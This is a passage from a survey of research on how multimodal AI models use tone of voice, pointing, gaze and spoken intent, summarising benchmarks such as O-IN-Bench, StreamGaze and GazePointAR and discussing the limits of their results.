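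To measure how much the tone affected the answers, they gave each model three kinds of input: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with a written note of the tone. From the scores, they calculated

recovery = (recording − transcript alone) / (transcript with note − transcript alone)

A recovery of 100% means that hearing the tone helped as much as reading about it.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
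|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | not tested | 59% |

Peng and Nuchged classify seven of these eleven results as underuse. The clearest case is DeSTA2.5-Audio, which answered "statement" for every clip unless the written note was included, although its internal states separated questions from statements perfectly. Among the other results, Phi-4's two emotion scores were low because the part that processes sound had lost much of the emotion before the language model received it. Qwen2.5-Omni's low score on VESUS looked more like misinterpretation, and Audio Flamingo 3 had almost no shortfall on CREMA-D.

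The researchers then changed the internal states directly by adding the average difference between a model's states for angry and neutral clips while the model was answering. A large enough change raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni called angry from 37% to 100%. Such changes also made models mislabel some clips from the opposite category. This shows that these states can influence the answer, but the changes work more like a general bias toward "angry" than a correction.

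The models may have missed some questions because their evidence was weak, rather than because they neglected it. The researchers estimated that the internal states of three of the four models held only 0.23 to 0.41 of a possible one bit of information about whether a clip was a question, whereas the written note practically revealed the answer. The score also counted only how many of the questions a model identified, so a model that always answered "question" would have received full marks.

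Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, found a similar gap using recordings of four people reading the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers given only a model's internal states, to identify the style. In the later layers of the part that processes sound, the probes were right 82–85% of the time on new speakers, compared with 14% for guessing. When the models were asked to describe the tone in words, Qwen2-Audio was right 19.7% of the time, Chroma 22.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni 53.7%.

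Chroma labeled the sentence "Go to hell!" angry in all seven speaking styles, even when the speaker was laughing or whispering. Qwen2-Audio labeled it angry or disgusted in six of the seven. Qwen2.5-Omni described the whispered version as whispering and the sad version as sad. Across all the sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni recognized 94% of the whispers, while Qwen2-Audio recognized 1%.

Koduru and colleagues attribute this to training. Qwen2.5-Omni was trained to produce speech as well as text, which would encourage it to retain information about how things sound, while Qwen2-Audio was trained to produce only text. This explanation is plausible because the parts of the two models that process sound are nearly identical. But the component that connects sound to language differs between them, and two models are too few to isolate one cause. Chroma was also trained to generate speech, and it still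 mostly followed the words.

The researchers tried to repair Qwen2-Audio by retraining only that connecting component, rewarding it for preserving style and penalizing it for preserving content. The model's descriptions still depended almost entirely on the words.

The gap between the probes' results and the models' answers somewhat exaggerates how much the models miss. The probes were trained on labeled examples of these seven styles, while the models had to describe the tone in their own words and were graded by a list of keywords. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni called some sad speech "sleepy", which was marked wrong even though sad speech is often slow and quiet.

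The audiobook study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis has a more extreme example. A probe on the language part of Qwen2-Audio correctly identified the level of emphasis for 74.4% of words, but the model got only 39.2% right when given the recording and asked. Labeling every word as unemphasized would have scored 48.0%. Much of the model's low score came from not doing the task, because in 14 of 20 free answers it just repeated the list of words without labels.

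### Replying to a tone of voice

Users rarely ask a model to name their tone, but they may want a reply that suits it. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, took 189 sentences that could express different emotions and used a speech synthesizer to say each with two different emotions. They prepared a spoken reply to suit each version. The model heard one version and chose between the two replies.

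Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55.2% of the time, or 65.3% when prompted to focus on the speaker's emotion. When given both spoken versions to match with the replies, it scored 91.0%.

Two recordings provide more evidence than one, but that explains only a small part of the improvement. In a standard statistical model of such choices, an unbiased listener who is right 65% of the time with one recording should be right about 71% of the time with two. The words probably also bias the AI model toward the same reply whichever tone it hears. When it hears both versions, that bias affects them equally, so its choice depends only on the difference in tone.

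Miller and colleagues also tested the two steps separately. In one test they asked the model to identify the emotion, and in the other they stated the emotion in writing before it chose a reply. On 19% of the items, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at both steps but still chose the wrong reply to the recording. GPT-4o more often failed to recognize the emotion. Human recordings gave very similar results. Five people who tried a sample of the items scored from 62% to 100%, so the right reply wasn't always obvious.

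The study examined such models as judges of voice assistants. A judge that relies mostly on the words could give full marks to an assistant that does the same.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested commercial systems that listen and speak in live calls: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Each system played the agent in three kinds of call. A language model wrote most of the caller's lines, and a speech synthesizer spoke them in a voice that conflicted with the words.

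| Call | Caller's words | Caller's voice | Outcome in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 911 dispatcher calls back after a dropped call | Everything is fine | Crying | The system ended the call in all 20 |
| A bank checks a transfer of $8,400 | I authorized it | Frightened | The system approved it in 19 |
| A food drive needs volunteers | Sign me up | Sarcastic | The system enrolled the caller in all 20 |

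The systems did the same when the voice was calm or sincere. But when Bartelds and colleagues played the opening clips and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems reliably recognized the tone. In the volunteer calls, the system was even told to listen for whether a caller who agreed was actually willing.

Stronger instructions helped in one case, the bank transfer. When told not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the voice suggested pressure, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 frightened requests and still approved most of the calm ones. An equivalent instruction for the 911 call changed the outcome in only one run of 20, although the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often. Simply telling the bank agent to pay attention to how the customer sounded made GPT Realtime 2 more cautious but no better at distinguishing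 frightened requests from calm ones, since it escalated three of five of each.

The words spoken could also change which accent the systems reported. Synthetic voices with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Three of the four systems mostly named the accent of the country the passage was about, and cited pronunciation details that weren't in the recording.

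The call experiment is small. Each system had five runs per condition, and every run of a condition began with the same synthetic clip, so the 20 runs are more like repeated calls from one person than calls from 20 people. Five people confirmed that they could hear the crying, fear and sarcasm, but none of them played the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how often a human bank officer would have stopped the transfer.

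### Training a model to use stress

If a model already represents tone but doesn't use it, a modest amount of training might fix that. Yosha and colleagues tried this with Qwen2-Audio. They had GPT-4o write sentences whose meaning depends on which words are stressed, then had a speech synthesizer read each one with two different stress patterns, using asterisks to mark the words to stress. The synthesizer often stressed the wrong word, so they checked the recordings with WhiStress, and around 4,500 of roughly 17,000 passed.

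The model, StresSLM, was trained first on all the recordings and then on the checked ones. Its tasks were to identify the stressed words and choose the right meaning, sometimes after explaining the meaning or writing out the sentence with the stress marked.

Qwen2-Audio had scored 53.2% on StressTest, barely above chance. StresSLM scored 86.2%, compared with 77.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a second set of recordings by four other speakers, StresSLM scored 87.6%, while Qwen2-Audio had scored 51.4%. StresSLM's speech recognition didn't get worse.

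In one comparison, the researchers left the part of Qwen2-Audio that processes sound unchanged and trained only the rest. The score still rose to 78.4%, and training the sound-processing part as well brought it to 83.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from making better use of what the model already extracted from the sound, which supports the diagnosis of underuse more strongly than any probe does.

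StresSLM's lead was less clear without the two options. When models had to explain in their own words what the speaker meant, a model judge gave StresSLM 3.70 out of 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.82 on the main set. StresSLM led by 3.83 to 3.29 on the recordings by four speakers. Both sets are in English. Every item has a stress pattern that carries a particular meaning, so the sets don't test whether StresSLM would read too much into ordinary emphasis, such as in a request for a recipe.

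### Pictures from expressive speech

Tone of voice can also guide image generation. *Seeing What You Say* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes VoxStudio, which generates images from spoken descriptions without converting them to text. One component turns the recording into a long sequence of vectors, and another condenses the sequence to about an eighth of its length. The condensed sequence then guides Stable Diffusion 1.5 in place of a text prompt.

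VoxStudio's training data came from pictures that already had emotion labels. A model wrote factual captions for them that avoided emotional words, and a speech synthesizer read each caption in a voice that matched the picture's label. This produced 247,000 recordings. In one example, when VoxStudio heard a caption about a black trash can against a white wall in a disgusted voice, it emphasized how unpleasant the trash was, while the text version drew a neutral scene.

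An automatic classifier found the intended emotion in 67.1% of VoxStudio's pictures and in 60.8% of those that Stable Diffusion made from the typed captions. Much of that difference came from training on emotional pictures. Training the image generator itself on these pictures as well narrowed the gap, with scores of 71.7% for speech and 69.4% for text. The pictures made from speech matched the words of the caption less closely, scoring 29.0 compared with 31.7 for those made from text.

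In a separate test, 26 people judged how well pictures conveyed the emotion in the voice, and on average 57% preferred VoxStudio's pictures. The text version received only the neutral caption. Adding "disgusting" to the prompt might have had the same effect as the disgusted voice, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

A typed word would also make clear what the emotion refers to. In VoxStudio's emotional training data, the voice always expresses the mood of the picture, but a real speaker's voice may express a feeling about something else. A tired parent who describes a birthday card in a flat voice probably still wants a cheerful card.

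## Pointing and gaze

Where a speaker points or looks can show what they are talking about, such as what has annoyed them when their voice reveals only that they are annoyed. When a customer in a shop asks "How much is this?" without naming the product, a human assistant follows the customer's finger or eyes to find it.

### "Put that there"

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) described an early system, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that combined pointing with spoken commands. The user sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen with a small magnetic sensor strapped to one wrist. The sensor tracked where the arm was pointing, and a white cross on the screen marked the detected location. A speech recognizer with a vocabulary of 120 words processed the commands.

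When the user said "Create a blue square there", the system drew the square where the cross was at the moment of the word "there". Bolt calls the word a "voice button" because it worked like a click. The user could pause for as long as they liked before saying it. The square was medium-sized by default, but color and shape had no default, so the user had to name them. "Put that there" used the voice button twice, at "that" to pick the object and at "there" to pick its destination.

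Neither pointing nor speech alone would have been enough for this command. An arm always points somewhere, so pointing alone doesn't show when the user means it or what they want done. The user could say "Move the blue triangle to the right of the green square" without pointing, but only if they knew what to call the object and had a landmark near the destination, which they wouldn't have in an empty stretch of screen.

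The system could also misrecognize speech. A later version, which Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen describe in *Put-that-there*, was built on the assumption that speech recognition would never be fully accurate. It asked the user aloud about ambiguous input.

### Two wrong guesses and a right answer

A second input channel can correct some recognition errors without the system having to ask the user. In *mutual disambiguation*, each channel produces a ranked list of possible readings, and the system picks the reading that best fits both lists.

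Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot "Pass me the pan" while pointing at a shelf that holds a pen, a pan and a can. The invented scores below show how well the sound or the pointing fits each object. All three objects are equally likely beforehand.

| Object | Speech | Pointing | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Pan | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Can | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

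The speech recognizer ranks the pen first and the pointing tracker ranks the can first, but multiplying their scores ranks the pan, the correct object, first. This works only if both channels pass on their full lists of scores. If each passed on only its top candidate, the robot would have to choose between the pen and the can, which are both wrong.

The calculation is Bayes' rule with one extra assumption:

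P(object | speech, pointing) ∝ P(speech | object) × P(pointing | object) × P(object)

Multiplying the first two factors assumes that, once the intended object is fixed, errors in one channel are unrelated to errors in the other. This is reasonable for speech and pointing, since mumbling a word doesn't change where someone points, but less so for two signals from the same headset. If the headset slips, its estimates of gaze and pointing may both shift toward the can. Multiplying two identical sets of pointing scores would raise the can's probability from 50% to 60%, because the system would count the same error twice.

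Oviatt (1999), in *Mutual disambiguation of recognition errors in a multimodal architecture*, tested the idea on over 2,000 commands that combined speech with pen gestures, given by native English speakers and speakers with foreign accents. Combining the channels reduced errors in recognizing spoken language by 41%. Speech recognition alone was much less accurate for the accented speakers, but the combined system was about equally accurate for both groups. Oviatt's overview, *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface*, recommends the approach particularly for accented speech and noisy places, where a recognizer's top result is least reliable.

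### Turning a glance into words

Language models made it possible to answer open-ended questions about whatever the user was looking at, but the early ones accepted only text. Lee, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *GazePointAR*, therefore built a voice assistant that describes the user's gaze in words. It runs on Microsoft's HoloLens 2, a headset that overlays images on the wearer's view:

1. The wearer says "Hey Glass" and asks a question. The system checks the question for any of 13 words such as "this", "there" or "she".
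2. If it finds one, the headset takes a photograph and records where the wearer is looking and pointing.
3. Image-recognition services label the objects in the photograph, read any text and look for famous faces.
4. If the wearer is looking or pointing at a labeled object, the system replaces the pronoun with the label and up to five pieces of text from the object.
5. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, answers the rewritten question.

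When a wearer looked at a bottle of mango juice, the system replaced "this" with "a bottle with text that says Naked Mighty Mango 290 Calories". The language model never saw the photograph, so, as with a transcript of speech, it lacked any visual detail that the description left out. When someone asked about a dog's breed, for example, the description contained only the word "dog".

Twelve people tried GazePointAR and two Google products on the same task, finding a pasta recipe that used a particular jar of sauce. These are the averages:

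| | Voice assistant | Google Lens (photo and text) | GazePointAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the query | 8.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Time taken | 26.3 seconds | 60.7 seconds | 37.4 seconds |
| Usability score out of 100 | 80.0 | 66.3 | 62.1 |

Participants ranked GazePointAR as the most intelligent of the three, but it was slower than the ordinary voice assistant and scored lowest for usability. Gaze saved them only about two words because the jar had a name on it, although three people weren't sure how to pronounce "Rao's". Gaze was more useful when the words were awkward to say. When asked to check an equation they had written on paper, all but one participant preferred to look at it and say "this" rather than read it aloud.

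Participants then asked 32 questions of their own, and GazePointAR answered 13 of them satisfactorily. The researchers built a second version with a better object recognizer and a newer language model, which received the original question and a description of what the wearer was looking at. The lead researcher wore it for four hours a day over five days and got satisfactory answers to 20 of 48 questions. The success rate barely changed, but the two results are hard to compare because the questions were different, the researcher was deliberately testing the system's limits, and he alone judged the answers from his own system.

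Many failures occurred because the recognizer had no label for the object, such as a piece of gym equipment. A current model could process the photograph directly, which should fix many of these. Other failures occurred because GazePointAR recorded gaze only once, after the question had ended. It couldn't handle "Which is healthier, this or that?" because the wearer looks at one food while saying "this" and another while saying "that". Bolt's system had avoided this by taking a separate reading for each word.

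*GesPrompt* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of timing with a language model in virtual reality. The system records when the user says each word. If a word leaves part of a command ambiguous, the system fills in that part from the gesture the user was making at the time. For example, someone who says "Make the table this wide" can show the width with their hands.

The problem is easier in virtual reality than in a shop or a gym. The software already has a record of what every object is and where it is, so the system doesn't have to recognize anything in a photograph.

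### Scores with and without gaze

Models that accept video can receive gaze more directly. Peng, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *In the Eye of MLLM*, and Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *StreamGaze*, both tested this with first-person videos from people wearing eye trackers. They tried three formats: coordinates written as text, marks drawn on the video frames, and a heat map of where the wearer had looked. Both teams tested the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are the percentages of questions it answered correctly:

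| Gaze information | *In the Eye of MLLM* | *StreamGaze* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Coordinates as text | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Marks on the frames | 49.7 | 42.9 |
| Heat map | 53.4 | 45.4 |

Only the heat map helped, and in *StreamGaze* it raised the average score by less than one point. With the heat map, scores there rose from 50.0% to 54.6% on questions about the present moment but fell from 42.3% to 39.4% on questions about earlier events.

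The gaze data helped some other models more. In Peng and colleagues' test, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL rose from 60.5% to 66.3% with the heat map, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 51.0% to 57.2%. GPT-4o mini gained less than two points in any format. People who could see the gaze marks scored 83.8%.

This test favors models that are given gaze data, because Qwen2.5-VL generated the questions from that data. One question is where a skillet is relative to the wearer's gaze, which a model without the data can only guess. The larger Qwen model's 5.8-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how much gaze data would help with ordinary requests.

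Another result from the same study makes it harder to tell what the test measures. Peng and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on about 500 of the questions and tested it on the rest, which came from different video collections. Its score rose from 54.0% to 69.5%. They suggest that such training helps models use gaze, but the test included no gaze data, so the higher score can't reflect better use of it. The model may have learned what kind of answer the question writer tended to mark as correct.

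The evidence that an eye tracker supplies information missing from the video is more convincing. When the larger Qwen model used its own estimate of where the wearer was looking instead of eye-tracker data, the average gain fell from 5.8 points to 1.0. The model made that estimate from the same frames, so it added no new evidence about the wearer.

In the main *StreamGaze* comparison, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 59.8%, while people scored 82.7%. The models received gaze as marks on the frames, a format that had lowered Qwen's average, so part of the gap may come from the format rather than from an inability to use gaze.

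### Following a finger

A model can see a pointing hand in a picture without a special sensor, but it still has to work out where the finger is aimed. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with first-person pictures and questions such as "How do I use this?" Some pictures came from a simulator, and eight volunteers recorded the others with smart glasses.

People answered 95.9% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.3% and GPT-5.2 Instant 59.3%, while random guessing would have scored about 30%. The models often chose an object that was close to the hand or stood out in the scene, instead of following the line of the finger. Much of this error seems to come from too little training on pointing. Training on simulated scenes, where software aims the hand precisely at a known object, raised another Qwen model's score on the real pictures from 58.1%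 to 72.0%.

Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, measured the effect of giving a model the gesture in a more explicit form. A separate program locates 21 points on the hand in each video frame, and a small network condenses their positions into a single token, which the model receives along with the frame. Adding these hand tokens improved performance on real videos from smart glasses by 6.5% over the same kind of training without them. Their largest model scored 68.1%.

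The hand positions come from the video, so the tokens, like GPT-4o's captions of film scenes, only make existing evidence easier to use.

These tests mostly use clear, deliberate pointing. *Beyond Language* (2026) pairs pointing with words in more than 15,000 samples, all using still images and standard index-finger gestures. In ordinary use, people may wave vaguely or not point at all. GazePointAR's participants used gaze for all 32 of their own questions but pointed for only six, mostly at things far away. Several thought pointing was unnecessary or extra work, and the lead researcher found it awkward in public.

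### Looking without wanting anything

Gaze takes less effort than pointing, but it is also less deliberate. A person may look at something because it is bright or moving, or because their eyes have to rest somewhere. If a computer acts on whatever the user looks at, the user can't look around without triggering unintended actions. The interface researcher Robert Jacob called this the *Midas touch* problem in 1990.

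The problem appears in the video tests too. Peng and colleagues found that quick eye movements could draw a model's attention to irrelevant objects. Gaze data made some models worse on medical scenes, where the wearers' eyes moved erratically.

One remedy is to ignore short looks. *StreamGaze* counts a look only if it stays in roughly the same place for at least two seconds, which leaves an average of 17.6 looks per video. With a one-second minimum, the average rises to 93.3. The minimum therefore largely determines what the system treats as attention, and a long one makes people stare. After more than 15 minutes with GazePointAR, the lead researcher's eyes grew tired from holding his gaze on things.

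A better remedy is to use the user's words to tell whether they want something, and gaze only to work out what. Suppose a shopper looks at 100 products and wants to know the price of one. An assistant that read out the price of each one would be wrong 99 times. Once the shopper asks "How much is this?", the assistant knows they want a price and only has to choose among the few products they looked at while speaking. Bolt's voice button worked on this principle, and so does "Hey Glass".

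Words don't remove every error. One GazePointAR participant wanted the system to handle "What is the object next to that chair?", where the speaker looks at the chair but asks about something else. Others didn't know where to look to indicate a whole equation or two objects at once. They wanted the system to show its interpretation before answering, so they could correct it. Bolt's system gave a simple form of this feedback by briefly fading the object the user had picked.

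The remedy is also unavailable to an assistant that must help before anyone speaks. *StreamGaze* includes alerts, but it gives the model the object to watch for in advance, so the intent is already stated in words. Even then, the open model InternVL3.5 raised many false alarms. Inferring from gaze alone that someone wants help would be much harder.

### What the headset has to record

GazePointAR takes a photograph only when a question contains a pronoun it recognizes, and it deletes the image after answering. This limits what it stores, but the first version still sent each photograph to Google and Amazon services for analysis. The headset also has to listen continuously for "Hey Glass". The lead researcher wore it in cafes, cinemas and hospitals, where a photograph could easily include people who had not agreed to be in it.

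Lee and colleagues recommend tracking gaze continuously to fix the timing problems, but they acknowledge that this could raise privacy concerns for wearers and bystanders. A participant who liked the idea had the same worry. A continuous record would include everything the wearer looked at but never asked about, such as a stranger's face or a medicine on a pharmacy shelf.

How much gaze data the system has to keep depends on the question. A few seconds, stored on the headset and then erased, would be enough for questions about "this or that" and perhaps about a car that has just driven past. The lead researcher also asked where he had left his keys, which would require a record of the whole day, because nobody knows in advance which glance at a table will matter.

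## Spoken requests in video calls

In a typed chat, pressing Enter shows that a message is for the model, and a headset can wait for a wake phrase such as "Hey Glass". An assistant on a video call, however, picks up the user's questions along with the television, jokes and remarks to other people in the room. It has to decide whether anyone wants its help before it can work out what kind.

In *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026) test both steps with a benchmark called O-IN-Bench. A model receives a complete video clip with sound and no typed question, then either writes one reply or outputs a marker for staying silent.

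### What earlier datasets left out

Research on intent in video began with labeling the purpose of each remark. In *MIntRec*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) cut 2,224 clips from the television comedy Superstore, averaging 2.4 seconds each. Five students labeled what the speaker was doing, choosing from 20 options such as "complain", "joke" and "ask for help", and the researchers kept clips on which at least three students agreed. In *MIntRec2.0*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) expanded the collection to 15,040 clips from three series, with 30 labels and a tag for remarks that fit none of them.

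Sound and video added little accuracy. On the first dataset, a small language model given only the words chose the right label 70.9% of the time. The best system with words, sound and video scored 72.7%, and people scored 85.5%.

In *Text Takes Over*, Mullick, Sharma and colleagues (2025) blanked out the words, sound and video in every combination to find the smallest combination a trained model needed to label each clip. Words alone were enough for 69.7% of the clips in MIntRec and 57.9% in MIntRec2.0. People who judged a sample of clips thought over 80% depended mainly on words. Someone who says "thank you" is usually thanking somebody, but "great job" can be praise or a taunt depending on the speaker's voice and face.

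After training, Mistral-7B, a text-only model, scored 82.9% on MIntRec, about ten points higher than the best system that used text, sound and video. Its lead comes partly from being a much stronger language model than the one in the multimodal systems, so the result doesn't show that sound and video are useless.

The researchers then removed the clips that most of their text-only classifiers had labeled correctly, about 70% of MIntRec, and Mistral's score fell to 32.4%. A large fall was inevitable because the remaining clips were the ones that text models got wrong, including any with doubtful labels. GPT-4o is a more useful comparison because it was not trained on the clips. Video frames had not helped it on the full test, but on the remaining clips they raised its score from 44.9% to 52.9%, a difference of only about nine clips out of 108.

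Even a dataset without the text problem would not show whether a model can help someone, because the characters are talking to each other and the label "ask for help" doesn't specify who should help or how.

*MultiVox* (Selvakumar, Seth and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a video call, with 1,000 spoken questions to an assistant, each accompanied by a picture or video. Voice actors recorded most of the questions. The questions come in pairs with the same words and picture, but a different voice or background sound that changes the right answer. For example, someone who whispers "Am I being too loud?" in a library needs reassurance, while someone who asks it at normal volume should be told that they are.

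On MultiVox, people's answers averaged 4.35 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini picked up the necessary visual detail about 92% of the time but the necessary sound detail only 55–77% of the time, depending on the type of question. Its two answers were essentially the same in 57% of the pairs analyzed. A model therefore can't do well on MultiVox by relying on the words alone, but it never has to decide whether to answer, because every recording is a question for the assistant.

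### The wet painting

In one O-IN-Bench clip, paint runs down a watercolor on a tilted board. An off-screen instructor says, "Watch how the paint flows. Keep the board tilted." Another student says that it's raining outside. The user then turns to the camera and asks, "What should I do next with this wet painting?"

Laying the wet painting flat to dry, as is usually advised, would spoil this exercise. The assistant has to find the question among the other remarks, apply the instructor's comment to it and ignore the weather.

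Each clip has its own three criteria. The language criterion (L) requires a reply in the user's language. The intent criterion (I) requires the reply to address the right person and request in a suitable form, and the content criterion (C) requires help that fits the facts and constraints of the scene. Each counts as 1 if the reply passes and 0 if it fails, and the score is

score = L × I × (1 + C) / 2

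A reply that passes on language and intent but fails on content therefore gets half credit. The replies below are invented:

| Reply to the painter | Intent | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the window before the rain gets in." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Keep watching how the paint flows, but lay the board flat." | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Keep the board tilted and watch where the paint runs." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

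The intent and content criteria can overlap. In this clip, the intent criterion also requires the reply to follow the aim of the class, so "lay it flat to dry" might fail both.

The benchmark has 1,000 clips in Chinese and English, divided into five categories:

- *Interaction management* concerns whom to answer, when to answer and which background speech matters.
- *Situated request interpretation* means connecting a request to the objects and events it refers to.
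- *Implicit intention reasoning* covers needs that the user only hints at through words, voice, face or activity.
- *Request integration* combines a request with later changes, gestures or other people's needs.
- *Response deliberation* concerns the form of the reply when the goal is unclear, the evidence is insufficient or the user is mistaken.

AI models produced the clips. One wrote a script in which every necessary clue was visible or audible, and another turned it into a video. Others compared the video with the script and corrected the scoring criteria. Clips that failed the checks were discarded.

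This design solves a problem with the earlier tests of questions about pictures, which rewarded only some kinds of reply. In O-IN-Bench, the right response may be direct help, a clarifying question, a cautious conclusion, a correction or silence, so a model that always asks or always guesses will do badly.

### Recognizing a request and satisfying it

Xin and colleagues tested 30 model configurations, including some models both with and without extended reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest overall score, 59.6 out of 100. The next four scored within 2.3 points of it, too close to rank the five firmly with 1,000 clips.

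When a reply was needed, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 74.4% of the intent judgments but only 42.6% of the content judgments. So when it addressed the right request, it gave suitable help at most 57% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 4.6 points higher on intent but 10.1 points lower on content.

The scores varied greatly with what the situation required:

| What the assistant has to do | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Best of the 30 |
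|---|---|---|
| Answer a direct request | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Follow a request that the user revises aloud | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Ask about an unclear goal | 47.6 | 61.0 |
| Correct a false premise | 47.0 | 57.8 |
| Respect limits shown by gestures or other nonverbal signals | 41.9 | 44.2 |
| Recognize that the evidence is insufficient | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| Meet several people's needs | 22.2 | 25.9 |

The last row appears to be based on only 27 clips, so its best score is seven points out of 27. But all 30 configurations did badly on those clips, and 26 of them did worse on nonverbal limits than on spoken revisions, and worse still on several people's needs.

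Xin and colleagues conclude that recognizing a request and meeting its requirements are separate abilities. The scores distinguish replies that miss the request from replies that give the wrong help, but they don't show why the help was wrong. A model that tells the painter to lay the board flat may have missed the instructor's remark, or it may have understood the remark and still given bad advice.

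*Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish these cases. In its benchmark, ODU-Bench, the model has to state what the user wants and which parts of the scene are needed to understand the request, instead of replying. A model judge then checks the statement against a list of key points. In scenes with video, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 82.9% of the points contained in the spoken request, but only 44.7% of those that depended on the picture, other sounds, earlier conversation or other context. This suggests that many content failures in O-IN-Bench start with missed evidence.

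The 44.7% figure probably understates what the model detected, because a model can use a detail without mentioning it. In one scene, a user asks the assistant to "mute that sound" while a phone chimes. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite correctly identified this as a request to silence the user's mobile phone, but the judge marked one point as missing because the response didn't mention the hand holding the phone at the bottom of the frame.

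Chen and colleagues also tested whether understanding the request leads to better help. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied to 200 scenes twice, once with the video alone and once with a correct written account of what the user wanted or, if nobody wanted anything, a note saying so. Human reviewers, who didn't know how each reply was produced, preferred the one written with the account in 103 scenes and the other in 17, with 80 ties. Missed intent was therefore a common cause of poor replies. However, the written account also included the relevant context, so it helped the model answer the request as well as identify it.

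### Remarks meant for someone else

O-IN-Bench includes 147 pairs of clips that share a scene and a request but differ in one condition. In one pair, the user asks how to use the clear space in the middle of a table. They need a place to work in the clip where they are still painting, and a place to display the finished pictures in the clip where visitors are looking at them. In another pair, the user asks for a warning if water spills from a saucer, and it spills in only one of the clips.

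The top five configurations fully passed both clips in 19.5% of the pairs, close to the 19.0% expected if success on one clip were unrelated to success on the other. This doesn't mean that the models were guessing, because two opposite tendencies may have canceled out. A model that always gave the same reply regardless of the changed condition would almost never pass both clips, while a model that interpreted some scenes well and others badly would pass both more than 19% of the time.

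In 47 of the pairs, one clip calls for a reply and the other for silence. The top five models were good at noticing when a user had withdrawn a request, making the same decision for both clips in only 8.4% of the pairs that tested this. When the clips differed in whether the speaker was addressing the assistant or another person, the models made the same decision in 71.1% of pairs, usually by answering both. People typically say so when they withdraw a request, but where the speaker is looking may be the only sign that a remark is meant for a friend.

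The models varied widely around this average. Of the 18 pairs about who was being addressed (a count inferred from the percentages), Gemini 4 Argon made the same decision in five, while the other four models did so in 12 to 16. On all the clips of this type, 26 of the 30 configurations scored below 50, the score a model would get by never speaking.

ODU-Bench found the same problem in a larger set of 447 scenes where nobody wanted anything from the assistant. Eleven of the 14 models responded in more than half of these scenes. In one, a woman faces her companion, makes eye contact, and asks the companion to look up a typical day for a data analyst. Three leading models treated the request as meant for them. Models responded especially often to requests from a television or a voice in the background.

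The instructions may have encouraged some of these errors by telling models that a demand could be implicit, such as a complaint or something the user says to themselves. But the models were also about 7 to 8 points worse than average at understanding indirect requests. They seem to rely too much on whether a sentence sounds like a request, so they answer questions meant for others and miss needs that people only describe.

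Such errors could be a constant nuisance in ordinary use. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest false-alarm rate in ODU-Bench's video scenes, at 27.5%. If people in a household made ten request-like remarks to each other for every request to the assistant, an assistant with that rate would interrupt almost three times for every real request. The false-alarm rate in homes should be lower, because these scenes were designed to mislead, but far more of the talk in a home isn't meant for the assistant than in O-IN-Bench, where only 11.3% of clips call for silence.

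Staying silent is only useful if the model also speaks when someone needs it to. The 72-billion-parameter video-SALMONN 2+ stayed silent in 83.2% of the O-IN-Bench clips that required silence, but it also stayed silent in most of the other clips and scored 9.6 overall.

### Replacing the sound with a transcript

Xin and colleagues also ran a test that kept the video and sound but added the user's request as text. This improved the scores of 27 of the 30 configurations. Of those examined, the weakest gained most and the strongest changed little. The added text clarifies the words and separates the request from everything else people say. It also gives the model a hint about whether to respond, since there may be no request to add when nobody is addressing the assistant.

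The other test replaced the sound with a timestamped transcript of all the speech and kept the video. This improved 21 configurations, which shows that many models process written words better than spoken ones, much as GPT-4o interpreted film scenes better from its own captions.

When a transcript replaced the audio, the strongest models kept their scores or improved. The middle-ranked models examined got worse, which suggests they had been using some of what the transcript left out. The overall score combines the benefit of the transcript with the loss of tone, background noises and clues to who is speaking, so these results don't show that sound is unnecessary.

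The result also depends on the mix of clips. The transcript of the painting scene still includes "Keep the board tilted", so a model can give the right advice without hearing the instructor. Losing the sound would matter much more in a clip where the user sounds upset or an appliance starts beeping. Models often fail to use tone even when they detect it, so losing the sound may also hurt their performance less than it would hurt a person's.

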